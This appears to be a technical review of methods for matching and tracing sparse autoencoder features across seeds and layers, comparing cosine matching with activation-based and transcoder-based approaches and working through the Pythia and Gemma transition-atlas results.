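Two features with nearly the same direction can still behave differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP by comparing the effect of removing a feature with the effect of removing its closest counterpart in an SAE trained with a different seed. The removal "carries" if the two effects differ by at most half the size of the first effect.

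Across three settings, removals carried over for 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs. None did when the matches were shuffled among the features. No removal in these settings carried over unless the encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7. Meeting this condition was not sufficient, since 208 of the 512 pairs that met it at layer 6 of DINOv2 failed.

The reason is clear from what the two features add to the state. Let $c$ be the cosine of their decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their activations across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall activation strengths. The squared difference between their contributions, relative to the squared size of the first, is

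$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

If the directions are identical and the features are equally strong ($c = r = 1$), this is $2 - 2\rho$, which is below 0.25, the equivalent of the cut-off above, only if $\rho$ is above 0.875. If the decoder cosine is 0.9 instead of 1, $\rho$ must be above about 0.97. Cosine matching measures $c$ but not $r$ or $\rho$.

A rule based on this quantity correctly predicted the outcome of the removal test for at least 98.7% of pairs on the main set of test images, without running the later layers. A flow graph could use a similar check for features in the residual stream. The check would need a sample of text, but it would flag links between features that point the same way yet are active on different tokens. These results come from image models and from pairs at the same layer, so the thresholds might differ for language models.

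### Matching by activations

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, argue that decoder directions from different layers aren't directly comparable, because each SAE learns to reconstruct a different distribution of states. Their method describes a feature by the states in which it is active. For each feature, they take the 500 tokens on which it is most active and give each token a weight proportional to the activation:

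$$w_t = \frac{a_t}{\sum_s a_s}.$$

The two features belong to different layers, but the model processes the same tokens at both, so the method uses the states from the target feature's layer for both features. Each feature then becomes a weighted cloud of points in the same space.

The distance between two clouds is the smallest amount of work needed to turn one into the other, known as the Wasserstein distance. If $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from point $p$ of the first cloud to point $q$ of the second, the distance is

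$$W = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\,\|\mathbf{x}_p - \mathbf{x}_q\|,$$

where the amounts moved must add up to the weights of both clouds. Suppose that two features are active on the same two tokens, whose states are 4 units apart. One feature has 75% of its weight on the first token, and the other has 50%. Moving 25% of the weight over a distance of 4 costs 1, so the distance is 1. To save time, the method calculates it only for the 25 candidates whose average states are closest to the target's.

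Cao and colleagues compared their method with cosine matching on 100 features for each pair of layers. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a caption for each feature from its activating text, then judged whether the captions of matched features were similar. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs it called similar, averaged over five runs. They matched later features to earlier ones, as a flow graph does:

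| Model and layers | Activation distance | Direct cosine | Chained cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 6 to 5 | 68.2% | 66.2% | – |
| GPT-2, 11 to 5 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-2, 11 to 0 | 17.2% | 12.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 13 to 12 | 58.6% | 20.4% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, 25 to 12 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 25 to 0 | 34.8% | 8.4% | 4.4% |

For adjacent GPT-2 layers, cosine matching did about as well as the activation method, which takes more compute. Their scores differed by two percentage points on 100 features, which could easily be chance. Repeating the activation method on the same features changed its score from 68.2% to 72.2%.

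The gap for Gemma is much larger, but it doesn't test feature flow as Laptev and colleagues use it, because they never match one MLP output to another. The GPT-2 SAEs were trained on the residual stream, whereas the Gemma SAEs were trained on MLP outputs. Features can persist in the residual stream, but an MLP output contains only what that MLP writes, so there is no reason to expect the next MLP to write the same feature in the same direction.

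If the judge is right, 58.6% of the features in one Gemma MLP's output had a counterpart with a similar meaning in the previous MLP's output, and cosine matching missed most of these counterparts. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion that MLPs write the same features in different directions.

However, the judging may favor the activation method. The captions given to the judge were based on the text that activates each feature most strongly, and the activation method selects matches using much the same information, while cosine matching uses no text. Cao and colleagues also replaced features with their matches and measured how well the model still predicted text. For adjacent GPT-2 layers, the loss was 3.775 with their method and 3.774 with cosine matching. But this measure hardly separates good matches from bad ones, since a third method with an accuracy of only 8.6% had a loss of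 3.785.

In a smaller test that didn't rely on the captions, volunteers compared matches for features that respond to particular sums of two digits, such as a feature that is active only when the first number is 5. They rated the matches from the activation method substantially higher than those from decoder directions. All the features came from a single MLP layer, so drift between layers can't explain the difference.

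Most of the advantage seems to come from using activations rather than from the Wasserstein distance. A simpler version that compares only the average state of each feature scored 66.4% for adjacent GPT-2 layers and 55.2% for adjacent Gemma layers. For Gemma layers 25 and 12, it scored 39.6%, higher than the full method. Using only the most activating token for each feature gave 37.6% for adjacent Gemma layers, well above the 20.4% for cosine matching.

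Over longer distances in GPT-2, chained matching did worse than direct matching, although Laptev and colleagues chose chaining because they expected direct matching to do poorly. From layer 11 to layer 5, direct cosine matching was right 20.0% of the time and chained matching 7.8%. If each of the six links were independently right 66.2% of the time, the whole chain would be right $0.662^6 \approx 8.4\%$ of the time, close to the measured 7.8%. For the 11 links from layer 11 to layer 0, the same calculation gives about 1%, but the measured figure was 5.4%. It may be higher because the judge rates some unrelated features as similar, and because a chain can return to the right topic after a wrong step.

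Matching the two ends of a chain directly takes only one more search, so a flow graph could show both results. Where they differ, either the direction has changed too much for direct matching or the chain includes a wrong match. Comparing the features' activations on text would help to tell which.

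## When one predecessor is not enough

A high cosine similarity between two decoder directions shows only that the features write similar vectors to the residual stream. The later feature responds to the earlier one only if its encoder row detects what the earlier feature wrote, or what a layer computed from it. Even then, it may need a second input to become active. In September 2026, Droste and colleagues published a search for pairs of features that together predict a third. In Pythia-160M, most of the strong effects they found involved features with low decoder similarity, although links with high similarity usually had strong effects.

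### Writing and reading

Suppose a target feature has decoder direction $\mathbf{f} = (1, 0)$ and encoder row $\mathbf{e} = (0.6, 0.8)$. The cosine between the two is 0.6, which is close to the average in the early layers of Gemma Scope. The previous layer has two features, $p$ and $q$:

| Earlier feature | Decoder direction | Cosine with $\mathbf{f}$ | Dot product with $\mathbf{e}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
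| $p$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| $q$ | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |

Cosine matching picks $p$, but if both features have an activation of 10, $q$ adds 10 to the target's value before the threshold and $p$ adds only 6. The two measures are guaranteed to agree only when the target's encoder row and decoder direction are parallel.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* compared encoder rows with the model's input embeddings, and decoder directions with the matrix that scores possible output tokens. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many encoder rows picked out a cluster of related input tokens, but almost no decoder directions promoted a cluster of related output tokens. The encoder pattern had nearly disappeared after the first third of the model, and by the final layer more than half of the decoder directions promoted such a cluster. In Gemma 2, the two comparisons gave similar results. The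 models differ partly because Gemma uses one matrix for both input embeddings and output scores, while Llama uses two. The rest of the difference comes from Gemma's SAEs, whose encoder rows and decoder directions are more alike than those of Llama's SAEs.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small artificial network with known features and matched each feature to the closest decoder direction, ignoring the sign. In a good SAE, all 22 features had a match of at least 0.9, but two of the matched entries never became active in 500 samples that contained their feature. Both had decoder directions pointing opposite to the feature. Setting these entries to a negative value by hand still produced the feature in the network's output, so they could write the feature but not detect it. Feature flow ignores negative cosines and would skip both. In a worse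 SAE, an entry with a match of 0.92 also remained inactive, which Bal attributes to the TopK step selecting other entries instead. The correlation between cosine similarity and the effect of removing an entry was also weaker in the worse SAE, at 0.47 compared with 0.86 in the good one.

### The decoder-to-encoder product

Researchers using transcoders compare the earlier feature's decoder direction with the later feature's encoder row. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why ordinary SAEs make this difficult. An MLP has many nonlinear neurons, so the effect of a feature before the MLP on a feature after it depends on the input. If removing a feature for Polish surnames switches off a later feature on one text, that doesn't show whether English surnames could also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature always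 does.

A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider network that has few active units:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) \approx D\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{c}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the MLP's input. Each feature is now one unit of the stand-in MLP, so the nonlinearity is inside the feature, and the direct path from one transcoder feature to a later one is linear. To see this, take a later feature with encoder row $\mathbf{e}'$. Before the ReLU, its value is $\mathbf{e}' \cdot \mathbf{x}'$ plus a bias, where $\mathbf{x}'$ is the sum of everything that earlier blocks wrote. That sum includes $z_i\mathbf{d}_i$ for each active feature $i$ of the earlier transcoder, so feature $i$ contributes

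$$z_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}').$$

The dot product depends only on the weights, so only the activation $z_i$ changes with the text. The formula gives a feature's share of the later activation only when the later feature is active, because the ReLU otherwise outputs zero. It also covers only the direct path. Dunefsky and colleagues have a separate formula for paths through attention heads.

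One of their case studies shows that a single feature can have many inputs. They chose a layer 8 feature of GPT-2 small at random and tried to work out its meaning without reading any text that activates it. The largest contributions from the current token came from semicolon features. Others came through attention from features for years, surnames and an opening parenthesis on earlier tokens. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons inside citations, and the texts that activate it most strongly confirmed this. A flow graph would give this feature at most one predecessor at each site, all at the same token.

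Plain cosine matching did better than this product in the 2025 comparison on layers 14 and 15, but Laptev and colleagues scored the matches by how well they predicted the next layer's state. That score favors pairs of features with similar decoder vectors, whether or not the earlier feature activates the later one.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use the same product to build an attribution graph, which traces the sources of a model's output on one prompt. They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They also fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at the values they have on the prompt, which makes every direct path between features linear. The link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ then has the weight

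$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear paths from its decoder vectors to the encoder row of $t$. The incoming links add up to the target's value before its threshold. A target can therefore have any number of predecessors, each with a measured share.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Before the threshold, a feature computed directly from the two numbers has a value equal to one amount from the first number plus another from the second. If such a feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, because the values for the two pairs of sums have the same total. Neither 1+3 nor 2+4 equals 5, so a feature for "the sum is 5" can't come directly from the two numbers, and the model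 needs intermediate features for particular pairs. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a final 6, the features for the pair weakened and the model answered 98 instead of 95. When they reversed the features for a final 9, it answered 91.

An attribution graph describes one prompt, while a flow graph is supposed to hold for all of them. The decoder-to-encoder product on its own doesn't depend on the prompt either, but it suffers from interference: two features that are never active together can still have a large product. To correct for this, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the product $V_{ij}$ for source $i$ and target $j$ by a measure of joint activation:

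$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

A pair of features that is never active together now scores zero. But many pairs with tiny products score high because they are often active together, so the correction does more than remove interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the corrected score depends on the dataset, which limits its use as a measure of weights. Cosine matching, like the raw product, can give a nonzero score to features that are never active together.

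Attribution graphs require a trained transcoder. When the largest one for an 18-layer test model replaced the MLPs outright, it reproduced the model's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. For a single prompt, the method adds the remaining error back. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually removing the first feature. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show why the model attends to one token rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) later added explanations of those patterns.

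### The transition atlas

Droste and colleagues keep ordinary SAEs but look for pairs of features that combine into a later one. They write a candidate as $s + u \to t$, where $s$ is a residual feature before a layer, $u$ is a feature in that layer's MLP output, and $t$ is a residual feature after the layer. They call a ranked list of these triples a transition atlas.

Their main atlas covers the step from layer 7 to layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They trained three TopK SAEs for it, with 33,024 features each, of which 100 are active on any token. They then ran the model on 20 million tokens and stored the 64 strongest features per token from each SAE. To find out how much the MLP changes a target, they encoded the layer 8 state with and without the MLP output:

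$$\Delta\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{Enc}(R_8) - \mathrm{Enc}(R_8 - M_8).$$

On each token, they kept the triples with the largest values of $|z_s\,z_u\,\Delta z_t|$, which requires both sources to be strongly active and the MLP to change the target a lot. This left 199 million candidates. They then set minimum counts for single and joint activations and pruned further, which left 262,735.

Each remaining triple gets an interaction score. With $z$ for the target's activation and $\mathbb{E}[z \mid s]$ for its average on tokens where $s$ is active, the score is

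$$I = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z \mid s, u] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathrm{std}(z)}.$$

It is high when the target is much more active with both sources than their separate averages would suggest. The researchers then tested the triples by ablation on 4 million tokens. Wherever $s$ and $u$ were both active, they removed $u$ from the MLP output and measured the target's new activation $\tilde{z}$:

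$$A = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z \mid s, u] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde{z} \mid s, u]}{\mathrm{std}(z)}.$$

An effect counts as strong here if the target rises or falls by at least two of its standard deviations ($|A| \geq 2$).

A small example shows how two features can produce a third only together. Let $s$ write along (1, 0, 0) and $u$ along (0, 1, 0), each with an activation of 5. The target's decoder direction and encoder row are both (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), so its cosine with each source is 0.6. Each source adds $0.6 \times 5 = 3$ to the target's value. With a threshold of 4, the target is silent when only one source is active and has an activation of 6 when both are. With a threshold of 2, either source is enough. If $s$ and $u$ are each active on 10% of tokens, independently of each other, the scores are:

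| | Threshold 4 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target with one source | 0 | 3 |
| Target with both sources | 6 | 6 |
| Interaction score $I$ | 8.1 | 0 |
| Ablation score $A$ for removing $u$ | 10.1 | 2.4 |

The interaction score separates the two cases, but the ablation score doesn't, because it exceeds 2 in both. A strong ablation effect therefore shows that the target depends on $u$, but not that it also depends on $s$.

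The interaction score also misses some cases. If $u$ is active only on tokens where $s$ is, then $\mathbb{E}[z \mid s, u]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[z \mid u]$, and the numerator reduces to $\mathbb{E}[z] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid s]$. This is negative whenever the target is more active than usual when $s$ is active. A triple in which the MLP feature depends entirely on the residual feature would therefore get a low score, even though it is a clear case of one feature acting through another.

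### Precision and recall

Of the 262,735 triples in the Pythia atlas, 38,125 (14.5%) had a strong effect. In 88.0% of these strong triples, the target's cosine was below 0.7 with both the residual feature and the MLP feature, and in 62.1% both cosines were below 0.4. In most of the strong triples, the target's cosine was close to zero with the residual feature and moderate with the MLP feature.

Those figures concern what cosine similarity misses. Its hits look much better. Among triples in which the MLP feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect, nearly five times the overall rate. In the terms used for search engines and medical tests, 70.2% is the precision of the cut-off, the share of selected triples that are strong. Recall is the share of all strong triples that the cut-off selects. The published counts give both:

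| Cosine of MLP feature and target | Triples | Strong effects | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% | 5.9% |
| At least 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
| Any | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% | 100% |

Accepting a high cosine on either side raises recall at a cut-off of 0.7 to 12.0%, the complement of the 88.0% above. For this pair of layers, 0.5 is a better cut-off for the MLP feature than 0.7, since it gives over 70% more strong triples with almost the same precision. The 2,644 triples between the two values have a strong-effect rate of 61%, compared with only 13% for those below 0.5.

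The recall figures don't translate directly into a miss rate for flow graphs. Laptev and colleagues take the closest match whatever its cosine, and for steering they keep MLP features with cosines as low as 0.15, so their method would include some of the links that fall below 0.7 here. It would also leave out links above 0.7 if another MLP feature were closer. Droste and colleagues count triples, so an MLP feature that strongly affects a target and appears in the atlas with 50 different residual features can add up to 50 to the total of strong effects, though a flow graph would need only one link to capture it.

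### The result for Gemma

Droste and colleagues repeated the analysis for layers 21 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using the public SAEs from *Gemma Scope 2*. The atlas has 231,198 triples, but to save time they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked. Of these, 12,139 had a strong effect. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the strong triples and below 0.4 in 18.9%, so cosine similarity missed far fewer of them than in Pythia.

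They also checked how many of the 12,139 triples would be in the top 30,000 if triples were ranked by cosine alone. The top 30,000 contained 68.2% of them when ranked by the cosine between the MLP feature and the target, and 13.8% when ranked by the cosine between the residual feature and the target. If both rankings covered the whole atlas, 30,000 triples picked at random would have contained 13.0%, so the second ranking was hardly better than chance.

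The two models can't be compared directly, because the Gemma figures cover only the highest-ranked triples. The SAEs also differ in size, training and sparsity. The lower miss rate in Gemma might come from any of these, or from the model itself.

### What the ablation measures

The residual feature's cosine predicts the ablation's effect poorly because the ablation removes $u$ and never $s$. Testing the link between $s$ and the target would require removing $s$ and measuring the target. Droste and colleagues removed residual features in a smaller experiment, but they measured the MLP feature. Its activation fell by at least two standard deviations for 3,765 of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs (91.9%), with a median effect of 40.6. Pythia suits this experiment because its attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, as Dunefsky and colleagues note, so the MLP reads the previous layer's stream before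 attention has changed it.

Together, the two experiments support a chain in which $s$ helps to activate $u$, and $u$ changes $t$, but they don't establish that $t$ needs both. It would help to also remove $u$ on tokens where $s$ is inactive. If $t$ changed just as much there, the triple would add nothing to the simpler link from $u$ to $t$. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

The direct link from $u$ to $t$ also explains how an effect can be strong when the cosine is low. As in the 2025 removal experiment, removing an MLP feature lowers the target's value before selection by exactly $z_u\,(\mathbf{d}_u \cdot \mathbf{e}_t)$. An MLP feature with an activation of 50 and a dot product of 0.1 with the target's encoder row still contributes 5. The target's encoder row may also point away from its decoder direction, as in the first example of this section. In a TopK SAE, removing one contribution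 can also push an unrelated feature in or out of the top 100. None of these effects requires an interaction with $s$.

The decoder-to-encoder product, multiplied by the average activation of $u$, would therefore have been an informative second baseline. If it recovered the strong triples that cosine similarity missed, the misses would be due to comparing the wrong pair of vectors, and a weight-based method could fix much of the problem. If it didn't, the case for searching triples would be stronger.

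### The cut-off and the choice of triples

For a sparse feature, the cut-off of two standard deviations can be a small change in activation. Suppose a feature has activation $a$ whenever it is active, and is active on a share $p$ of all tokens. Its standard deviation over all tokens is $a\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average feature in the Pythia SAEs is active on 100/33,024, or 0.3%, of tokens, which gives a standard deviation of $0.055a$. A fall of 11% is then enough to count as strong.

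| Share of tokens on which the target is active | Fall needed for $A = 2$ |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% |
| 0.3% | 11% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 20% | 80% |

The cut-off thus favors rare targets, and the median effect of 40.6 is less dramatic than it looks, because switching off a feature that is active on 0.06% of tokens would give about the same number. A percentage change, like the one Laptev and colleagues used, would be easier to compare between features.

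The choice of triples matters even more for recall. The atlas keeps triples in which the MLP changes the target substantially. A feature that passes through the layer has a $\Delta z$ near zero and drops out, although the cosine between residual features should work best for such features. The low recall therefore applies to features that an MLP changes or creates, and is weak evidence about the translated features that make up long stretches of a flow graph. Because of the pruning, 38,125 is also not the total number of strong transitions between the two layers. Droste and colleagues acknowledge this by describing the atlas as built for precision rather than completeness. They also call the results preliminary, since the results cover one pair of layers in each model and no attention features.

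### Cosine similarity as a first filter

Cosine matching takes far less compute than a search for triples. For a single layer, the atlas required running the model on 20 million tokens, sorting through 199 million candidates and running the model again for the ablations. Extending it to every layer and to attention outputs would multiply that work, and including combinations of three or more sources, like those behind the citation feature in GPT-2, would increase it further still.

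A researcher could use cosine similarity to pick out the easy cases. In Pythia, MLP links above 0.5 had a strong effect about two-thirds of the time, so they are good candidates to check. The researcher would first compute the decoder-to-encoder product, which also needs no text, and then test whether the features are active on the same tokens. The next step would be to search for triples among the targets with no good match, which a flow graph would label unexplained. A target with a good match may still have other sources. In the example with a threshold of 4, moving the target's direction closer to $u$ would raise their cosine to 0.8, but the target would still need $s$ as long as $u$ alone stayed below the threshold. The researcher should therefore run the same search on some of the well-matched targets, to see how often they depend on more than one predecessor.
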